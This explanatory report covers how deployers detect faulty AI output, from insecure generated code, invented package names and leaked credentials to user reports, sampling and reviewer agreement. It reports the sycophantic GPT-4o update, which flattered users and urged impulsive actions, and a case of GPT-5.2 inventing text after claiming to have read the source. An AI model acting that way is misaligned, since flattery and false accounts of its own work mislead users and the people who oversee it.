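Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six leading models as coding agents. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw at three scales (a function, a file, or a large part of the project), which gave 450 tasks. The agent received a description of what the code had to do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests checked whether the finished program worked and whether it resisted a known attack.

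The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of the tasks, and the weakest did so on 16.4%. The researchers then gave four of the models the same tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code.

| Model | Code works | Code works and resists the attack | The same, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
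| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

About 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs were therefore vulnerable, compared with about 47% with the added sentence. A standing instruction to write secure code is easy to add and helps most of these models considerably, but their code still needs checking.

Every task came from a place where a real project had a security flaw, and the selection favoured flaws that were hard to fix, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Many everyday requests, such as resizing a picture, offer fewer opportunities for such flaws. But the tests tried only particular attacks, so some programs that passed may have other flaws.

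Ordinary conversations give lower figures. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran pattern rules on code that ChatGPT had written for real users. Their SQL injection rules matched in 61 of 970 conversations with database code. About 15% of the C and C++ samples called memory functions that are easy to misuse. But some of those calls may have been safe, and the rules can't find flaws that don't match a pattern. The two studies also differ in task and judging method, and these models were two to three years older than those in the 2026 test. Neither study gives the rate of vulnerable code at a particular company.

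#### The flaws that models and tools both miss

Success varied widely by type of weakness. The next table combines all six models' results on the tasks without the security sentence.

| Weakness | Code works and resists the attack | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% | A check close to the risky line |
| Injection | 23.9% | Keeping input separate from commands |
| Access control | 18.3% | A rule about who may do what |
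| Requests to forbidden servers | 2.4% | A rule about which addresses to refuse |
| Exposure of information | 0.7% | A rule about which data to withhold |

Wu and colleagues suggest that models avoid flaws that careful programming alone would prevent, but rarely infer an unstated policy. Static tools have a similar weakness. Data-flow analysis can help catch requests to forbidden servers, because it can trace an address from the user to a network request. It can't detect that the order page shows too much, because it hasn't been given the shop's rules about who may see an order.

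The shop can turn such rules into tests. For the order page, a test logs in as one customer, requests another customer's orders, and fails if any appear. Someone has to write the test, but it can then run on every new version of the page, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

A second model may also help, as it does with grading. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. No model solved the other 56% securely. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a model's coding ability is unrelated to the security of its code.

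### Invented package names

Developers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) suggests that this happens because training texts call some packages by informal names and because models apply naming conventions too broadly.

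Installing an invented package usually fails, unless an attacker has registered the name and uploaded malicious code under it, which is called slopsquatting. Registration is free, neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new publisher's first upload, and an attacker can query the models to find out which names they invent.

An early experiment showed that people do install such packages. As Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, a package that didn't exist, and published a harmless one under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation told The Register that counting installations caused by invented names is probably impossible unless model providers share more information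 (*LLMs can't stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*).

#### How common invented names are

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) was the first large study of invented packages. Half of its coding questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Installation commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which ones the task called for. They then compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm.

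Of 2.23 million package names in the answers, 440,445 (19.7%) weren't on the lists. These included 205,474 different names. The researchers chose 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each ten more times. The invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. Repeated names are the most useful to an attacker, who can expect other developers to receive them too.

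Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026:

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package mentions, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented share of package mentions, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model, DeepSeek V3.2) |
| Language with the higher rate | JavaScript | Python |

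The open model improved most, while the commercial models stayed close to the best of 2024. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took names only from the code and installation commands and did not ask the models for lists. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

The ranking again depends on the unit. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mention, 5.0%, but the lowest per answer, 2.2%. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package.

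#### Checking existence, age and publisher

Looking up each suggested package name in the registry doesn't show whether the package is safe. The lookup flags an invented name only until an attacker registers it, which is when the name becomes dangerous. At least 23 of the names that Churilov's models suggested had previously belonged to malware that the registries later removed.

A better check also covers the package's age and publisher. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned about it in training. But an assistant that can search the web may have found a new package legitimately, so a recent date is only a reason to investigate further.

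| What the registry shows | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No such package | An invented or misspelled name, or one of the company's private packages | Block the installation and keep checking the name |
| A package newer than the model's training data | A genuine new package, or an attacker's | Have a developer review it first |
| A package removed as malware | A name with a dangerous history | Block the installation |
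| An older package from an unexpected publisher | A lookalike | Compare it with the real project's website |
| An older package from the expected publisher | Probably the right package | Allow it, with the usual malware scan |

PyPI's records show the date of the earliest file still available, so a package can look newer than it is if its publisher deleted older files. A lookup that fails because the registry is busy should count as unknown. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two separate lookup methods agreed, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

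The shop should also recheck the names in its log. In Churilov's study, someone registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. A developer who reuses an old answer could install a package that didn't exist when the assistant suggested it.

#### False alarms about package names

Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, `import yaml` normally loads PyYAML. A checker that looks up every imported name will wrongly flag such packages as invented. When Churilov corrected this mistake and some smaller ones in an earlier version of the study, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

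Modules that come with the programming language cause similar errors, because they aren't in the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting them as invented raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. The rates are high because some of the eight models tested were very small. Giving the models relevant package information before they answered cut the rate to 11.5%.

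### Leaked credentials and personal data

Besides customers' addresses, an assistant can reveal a password or access key it found in a file. Most tools for finding credentials come from software development, where programmers often leave keys in their code by accident.

Format rules are the most common method. Many companies issue keys with a fixed beginning and length, which a rule can match. Email addresses, phone numbers and order numbers also have recognisable formats. Passwords don't, so some tools also measure how random a string looks, usually by its entropy. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it uses each character's share of the string and base-2 logarithms.

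| String | Entropy (bits per character) | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| `oaktable2026`, a staff password | 3.25 | Yes |
| `your-api-key-here`, a placeholder | 3.29 | No |
| A 40-character code that identifies a version of a program | About 3.7 | No |

Any entropy threshold low enough to flag the password also flags the two harmless strings. Entropy works better for long random keys, but identifiers that aren't secret look just as random.

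#### Measured misses and false alarms

Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, tested nine tools on 818 software projects containing 15,084 real secrets. Gitleaks had the highest recall, 88%, but only 46% precision. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, but its recall was below 52%. The researchers blamed most false alarms on overly general format rules and poor use of entropy. The tools missed secrets because rules were faulty or missing and because they skipped some file types.

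The tools have changed since then, but small faults in their rules still make them miss credentials. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake keys and placed them in different surroundings. Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.8% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Few real keys are affected, since only one in 64 keys of one common format ends that way. A different fault made one version of Gitleaks miss most types of credential when certain characters followed them.

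Developers usually test scanners on keys in quotation marks, but an assistant can put a key in the middle of a sentence, in a table or just before a full stop. Before relying on a scanner, the shop should insert fake keys into a few hundred of its assistant's past answers and count how many the scanner finds.

Trained detectors can remove many false alarms, but tests on artificial data can make them look better than they are. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used format rules to find 1,380 ChatGPT conversations that seemed to contain a secret. They then trained a classifier to tell real keys from placeholders, and it was right on 99.7% of artificial examples. It kept 209 of the real conversations, but only 111 of those contained real secrets, a precision of 53%. They don't report how many real secrets the classifier discarded.

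A tool can also recognize a secret by how a program uses it. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that traces data into the functions that open a database, where a password has to appear. It reached 92% precision and 90% recall on database credentials, while nine ordinary scanners stayed below 50% precision and 41% recall. The method can't find a password in an email because it needs code to trace. In ordinary text, a language model can judge each match in context, as *Argus* (2025) proposes, and discard obvious placeholders.

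#### Planted markers

The shop can add invented customers to its database, each with a unique name and address, and search every answer for those details. No real customer has any reason to see them, so a match almost certainly means a leak. The shop can do the same with fake access keys, and can also set an alarm that goes off when someone tries to use one.

Planted markers have low recall. Suppose the shop adds 100 invented customers to 100,000 real ones, and each leak reveals one record at random. Each leak then has about a 0.1% chance of exposing a marker, and after 1,000 leaks there is still a 37% chance that no marker has appeared. Markers are better at detecting large leaks, such as an answer that lists an entire table.

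#### What the recipient was allowed to see

A correct email address in an answer may be a leak or what the customer asked for. Both look the same, so the shop has to check whether the recipient is allowed to see the data. A checker can extract each email address, phone number and order number, look up its owner in the customer database, and flag the answer if the owner isn't the person in the chat.

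Some of these flags will be false. A customer who sent a chair to a friend can legitimately see the friend's address, so the checker should also allow any details that the customer supplied. This exception matters for credentials too, because 84 of the 111 conversations with real secrets in the ChatGPT study contained secrets that the user had typed in. Repeating a key to its owner doesn't reveal it to anyone new, although the key is now also in the shop's log.

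Private information without a fixed format is harder to detect. An answer might mention that a neighbour has just ordered a cot, with no name or number for a rule to match. One signal in *PRISM* (2026) is the share of three-token sequences in the output that also appear in the source material. If the shop compares answers with its private customer notes, a high share suggests copying, though a paraphrase can still get through. Limiting the assistant's lookups to the current customer's own records is safer, because the assistant can't reveal records it never received.

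### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI-written code

Some flaws get past every check and are found only after release, sometimes in software that thousands of organisations use. Researchers at Georgia Tech run *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker for which they start from published security advisories and trace some of these flaws back to AI tools. Many of the advisories have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability.

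For each advisory, the researchers look for the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the vulnerability, then use the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced it. Some coding tools leave a signature in their commits, such as a co-author listing or a special email address. If the researchers' software finds a signature in the earlier commit, a language model checks whether that commit really caused the vulnerability.

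By 24 March 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories published since May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. InfoSecurity Magazine, in *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, reported 6 such vulnerabilities in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. AI tools may be causing more flaws, but the count would also rise with wider use of the tools, more frequent signatures or more thorough searching.

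The true number is probably much higher than 78. The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and developers can remove a tool's signature or paste in code from a chat window, which leaves no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the project OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but that the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. The count also leaves out flaws that nobody has discovered or published, including most of those in companies' private software.

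Zhao also warned against treating the count as a ratio. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but the other advisories include an unknown number of AI-written flaws. The tracker also doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists, so it can't show whether such code is more or less secure than code written by people. Some of the 78 may be wrong too, since a language model makes the final judgment and the site carries a warning about possible errors.

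The furniture shop can trace its own code more reliably. If its coding assistant adds the trace identifier from the log to every commit, a developer who finds a flaw next year can look up the request, the model version and the original answer. The shop can then search the log for similar answers and warn the developers who used them. Later edits could remove the identifier from the code's comments, so the shop should also store it in the project's history.

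## Reports from users and outside audits

Scanners and graders look for kinds of error that somebody has described in advance. A person who acts on an answer can run into errors nobody expected, as the furniture shop's customer did when the warehouse refused the chair. The shop gets an explicit report if the customer complains that the assistant gave the wrong return period, but only a hint that something in the chat went wrong if the customer just phones the support desk to ask about returns again.

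### Explicit reports and behavioural hints

| Signal | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error flag or complaint | Which statement the user thinks is wrong | The user may be mistaken, or may dislike a correct answer |
| Thumbs-down | The user was dissatisfied | The reason may be tone, speed or a refusal |
| Correction typed into the chat | The exact claim in dispute | The user may be wrong, and the model may give in |
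| Rephrased question | The answer didn't meet the user's need | The original question may have been unclear |
| Undone edit | A developer rejected the assistant's change | The developer may have changed the plan |
| Call to support after a chat | The answer may have failed in practice | The call may concern something else |

An explicit report from a user can reveal a fault that no test covered. *GPT-5.2 Fabricated Text After Claiming Direct Source Access (Reliability / Trust Regression)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes how the model invented text after claiming to have read the source. The user added that earlier models had reliably disclosed when they couldn't open a text. The post can't show how many other people received invented text, and the user could only guess at the cause. OpenAI would need a record of the model's tool calls to check whether the model had opened the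 source.

Hints cover more people because they take no extra effort from the user, but they are harder to interpret. Participants in the NIST workshops thought organisations should make more use of telemetry, the usage data that software collects automatically. Rao and colleagues also report that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, can't establish for certain what a user intended by a request.

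A shop that runs a chatbot can check how well a hint, such as a later support call, predicts wrong answers by reviewing some chats with the hint and some without. Suppose reviewers find wrong answers in 12 of 200 chats that led to a support call within two weeks, and in 4 of 200 other chats. Errors are three times as common in the chats that led to a call, so those chats are a good place to look, but 94% of them contain no error.

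Some hints that an answer was wrong also arrive late. The chair customer typed "thanks", which satisfaction-tracking software would probably count as a success. The customer had no reason to call until the warehouse refused the chair, and the shop can connect that call with the chat only if its log includes the recipient identifier. Many conversations end after one message, so the shop can't rely on users rephrasing their questions to reveal errors in them.

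Insecure outputs often produce neither kind of signal. If a login form works, the developer has no apparent reason to undo it, even if it is insecure. When the assistant reveals one customer's address to another, the customer whose address was revealed isn't in the chat and may never find out.

### Why reports can fall while errors rise

The number of reports depends on what people notice as well as on how often the assistant is wrong:

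$$R = W n r + F$$

Here $R$ is the number of reports, $W$ the number of wrong answers, $n$ the share of wrong answers that recipients notice, $r$ the share of noticed errors that they report, and $F$ the number of reports about correct answers. The shop knows only $R$ until somebody reviews the reports. It then also knows $F$, but still not $W$, $n$ or $r$.

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions about returns each month. The shop then switches to a model that writes more fluently and sounds more certain. The example assumes that nobody reports a correct answer.

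| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 600 |
| Share of errors that customers notice | 30% | 10% |
| Errors noticed | 120 | 60 |
| Share of noticed errors that customers report | 25% | 25% |
| Reports | 30 | 15 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 280 | 540 |

A shop that estimates its assistant's error rate by dividing reports by answers could see the estimate fall from 0.3% to 0.15% as reports halve, while the true rate rises from 4% to 6%. The number of unnoticed errors would nearly double. The count leaves out the users the assistant misled most successfully, because they don't notice the errors. Comparing two independent sources of reports can help estimate how many errors both missed, but a single count can't.

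BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by public broadcasters, cites a survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The survey also found that people hold both news brands and AI providers responsible for errors in AI summaries, so some complaints may go to a newspaper that did nothing wrong and never reach the assistant's provider.

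Users who give feedback aren't typical of all users. One NIST workshop participant expected that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report problems if reporting takes too much effort or if they don't know they can.

Customers may give a correct answer a low rating because they dislike it. A customer may press thumbs-down when the assistant correctly refuses a refund on day 40, but thumbs-up if it wrongly says a refund is available. If the shop chose between two models by their ratings, it could pick the one that gives the wrong refund rule.

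Changes to the reporting process also affect the number of reports. Adding a button beside each answer might double $r$, and therefore the number of reports, without any change in the assistant. The shop should therefore record when it changes the button or the form. It can make reporting easier by attaching the conversation automatically and asking only which statement was wrong. It can also ask a random sample of customers whether the answer was right after the warehouse has processed their returns, when they are more likely to know.

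### Testing new models on flagged conversations

After the shop deals with a complaint, it can keep the question as a test for later models. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, and it removes identifying details first. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures whether the new model's response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged.

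GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. These two results can differ because a model can avoid the flagged error but make a different one. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 flagged conversations.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with any error | 600 | 570 |
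| Responses that repeat the flagged error | 450 | 250 |
| Responses with other errors only | 150 | 320 |

In this example, the newer model repeats 44% fewer of the flagged errors, but the number of responses with an error falls by only 5%. A deployer that tracked only repeats of flagged errors would greatly overestimate the improvement.

The choice of conversations can also favour the newer model. If the older model wrote the flagged answers, the set contains mistakes that the older model tends to make and few that only the newer model makes. Once the newer model has been in use for a while, a deployer can collect flagged conversations from both models and run each model on both sets.

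On the same kind of test, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were especially large at settings that give the model very little time to reason. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production, because the set is meant to capture especially error-prone cases. The test also starts from errors that somebody noticed, so it may be a poor measure of progress on errors convincing enough to go unnoticed.

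For some other faults, OpenAI uses a random sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It leaves out conversations with images or other media, has GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in each of the rest, and has a model label the results. From this, OpenAI predicted that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. Unlike the flagged conversations, a random sample can give an estimate of the rate in production, but the estimate is rough. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the simulated and actual rates of such faults typically differed by a factor of 1.5.

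Published figures are hard to use without details of the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then restored the original ones by the following evening. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, objected that the system card didn't even give the number of items in its hallucination test. The figures in the post may come from a different test than the one on flagged conversations.

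### How good ratings hid a fault in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores used in training to make some answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

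Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings during training, so good ratings in the A/B test were weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

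Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. Its test results were good, and it released the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

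The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, a problem that user ratings had helped to cause. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback may have helped to reveal the problem, but OpenAI doesn't specify which signal did.

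In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account a few days later added changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good.
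- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its A/B tests.
- For some releases, volunteers would try the model first and give direct feedback.
- It would announce small updates too, and explain their known limitations.

These were promises, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how well they worked. The furniture shop can apply the lesson cheaply by letting its returns staff try each new version and delay it if the answers seem wrong, even if its ratings are good.

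### An outside audit of news answers

Outside auditors choose the questions and check every answer, so they don't depend on users to notice errors. In one of the largest audits, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how four assistants answered questions about the news. The audit involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

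The organisers chose 30 questions from real searches by audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and didn't select for difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in a new chat each time, and asked the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. One broadcaster did this in two languages. Journalists evaluated 2,709 of the 2,760 possible answers.

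In all, 271 journalists took part, including some who rated extra questions on local topics. They didn't know which assistant had written an answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. They used five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes.
- Sourcing: whether the cited sources support the claims.
- Whether the answer separates opinion from fact.
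- Editorialisation: whether the answer adds a judgment that the cited source doesn't contain.
- Whether a reader without expert knowledge gets enough context.

For each criterion, the journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
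|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall figure considerably, which would be about 34% without it. The assistants differed much less on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers and 20% overall. Another 14% of answers had significant problems with context. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote, and some quotes appeared to be entirely invented.

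An answer could count towards the headline figure of 45% because it gave no source or too little context, even if every statement in it was true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by DW, one of the participating broadcasters, describes the figure as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented news content. The better figure for seriously inaccurate answers is 20%.

The results also depend heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Thousands of answers to 30 questions therefore don't give a precise error rate for news questions in general. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so the set probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Many broadcasters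 normally block assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get worse answers.

Project teams at each broadcaster checked all the significant issues the journalists reported. This would remove false alarms, but it wouldn't find serious errors in answers that a journalist had passed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between companies, but it doesn't prevent judging all of them too harshly.

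#### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had run a similar audit with answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. These figures are based on 362 answers in the first audit and 237 in the second. If the answers were independent, the 14-point fall would have a margin of error of about eight points, so it is probably real. The six-point fall in accuracy problems would have a margin of about seven points, so it could be due to chance.

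The first audit also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, so the comparison doesn't follow the same products over time. The second audit covers assistants from mid-2025, and AI companies have released newer models since. The BBC and EBU acknowledge that audits that need so much human work struggle to keep up with new models, and they argue for faster, more regular audits.

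### What outsiders can detect without the logs

Anyone who knows the right answers can audit a public assistant. A consumer group could ask the furniture shop's assistant 50 questions about returns and deliveries, compare the replies with the published rules, and probably find the 60-day error. It could repeat the questions next month, reword them, or put them to a competitor's assistant. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists many faults visible from outside, including invented links, false attributions, an over-confident tone, and answers that change inappropriately when a question is reworded.

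When an assistant cites its sources, the links can partly replace a log of retrieved documents. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a 2006 BBC article, which suggests it retrieved an old page and treated it as news. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information, so the model probably misused a good source. But when ChatGPT named the wrong pope, it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. That page didn't contain the claim, so an outsider can't tell where the answer came from.

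Outside auditors can't see what real users ask, so they can't use an audit result to estimate the share of users who receive a wrong answer. They may miss errors that depend on a customer's order history or the assistant's memory of earlier chats. A rare leak of someone's address is unlikely to appear in a few hundred test questions, and an auditor might not recognise the address as real.

Public collections of AI incidents don't fill these gaps. One NIST workshop participant observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each incident database uses its own criteria. If a model gives one furniture shop's customers the wrong refund rule, the error would probably never appear in these collections. Even if a consumer group finds the error and tells the shop, only the shop can search its log for the other customers who received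 the same answer.

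## Estimating how often outputs are wrong

User reports, automatic flags and outside audits all reveal errors, but the furniture shop can't tell from them what share of its assistant's answers are wrong. To estimate that, it has to review a random sample of answers, including ones that nobody complained about and no check flagged.

### Why flagged answers aren't enough

If the shop draws 1,000 of a day's 50,000 answers at random and reviewers find 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. The width depends almost entirely on how many answers the reviewers read, so a service that gives a million answers a day needs a sample of about the same size.

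Now suppose the shop also runs a check that flags 6.7% of answers, and reviewers read 500 flagged answers and 500 others.

| | Answers that day | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,350 | 500 | 134 | 898 |
| Not flagged | 46,650 | 500 | 1 | 93 |

The shop needs the second row because recall can't be calculated from the flagged answers alone. From the two rows together, the estimated error rate is 2.0% and the estimated recall is 91%. The recall estimate is very uncertain, because finding one error in 500 unflagged answers is compatible with anything from 2 to about 520 missed errors a day. Even if the flagged row were exact, recall could be as low as 63%. A shop therefore has to read many more unflagged answers to estimate its check's recall precisely.

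*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples this way every day at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking the platform's rules. Across policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Pinterest weights posts by views because one bad post can reach thousands of people. The shop could likewise weight a stored answer by the number of customers who receive it.

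### Sampling risky topics more heavily

If a tenth of the shop's answers concern refunds, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 100 of them. The shop can instead review 500 refund answers and 500 others, then weight each answer by its topic's share of all answers divided by the topic's share of the sample.

| Topic | Share of all answers | Share of sample | Weight | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
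| Refunds | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 40 of 500 |
| Everything else | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 5 of 500 |

The unweighted error rate is 4.5%, which is far too high because refund questions are half the sample. The weighted rate is (40 × 0.2 + 5 × 1.8) / 1,000, or 1.7%. The shop now knows the refund error rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points with only 100 refund answers. The estimate of the overall error rate is no more precise than before, at about 0.8 points either way, because the shop reviewed fewer of the ordinary answers that make up most of the traffic.

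*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of 31,132 add-ons for AI agents, used the same method. Only 11.5% of the add-ons came with scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of the sample so that they could study flaws in code. They then gave each sampled add-on with scripts a weight of 0.29 and each one without scripts a weight of 1.48.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that if the software sorts answers by topic poorly, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because people still judge a random sample within each group. A refund question filed under "everything else" can still turn up in that half of the sample. But the shop has to give every answer some chance of selection and record that chance. If it never samples chats in Spanish, weighting the other chats can't account for errors in the Spanish ones.

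Pinterest uses a risk score instead of fixed topics. It samples posts with probability proportional to the post's views times its score, then divides by that probability when calculating the rate. With the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few violations with low scores received very large weights.

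### Instructing and blinding reviewers

Two reviewers who both know the return rule can still disagree about the 60-day answer. One may compare it with today's help page, and the other with the page that the assistant read. Before the review starts, the shop should give reviewers written instructions to judge each answer by the rule in force on the day it was given. The instructions should also specify whether to judge claims or whole responses, and define minor, major and critical errors. Reviewers need a "can't tell" option, because a forced guess looks the same as a confident verdict in the results. The shop can try the instructions on 50 answers and rewrite the parts that cause disagreement.

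Reviewers should see the question, the answer and the relevant facts, but not the grader's verdict, the model version, the customer's rating or another reviewer's opinion. If they know that an answer was flagged, they may search it harder for errors and skim the rest, which makes the grader look more accurate than it is. The shop can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged answers in one queue, in random order. The BBC and EBU similarly hid the assistants' names from the journalists in their audit.

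### Measuring and settling disagreement

Suppose two reviewers separately judge the same 200 answers.

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer: right | 8 | 180 |

They agree on 93% of the answers, but mostly because nearly all the answers are right. Of the 20 answers that either reviewer called wrong, they agree on only six. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

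$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.93, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same share of "wrong" verdicts but assigned them at random. The first reviewer calls 6% of outputs wrong and the second 7%, so $p_e$ is 0.06 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93, or 0.878. Kappa is then 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so the shop should report the four counts alongside it.

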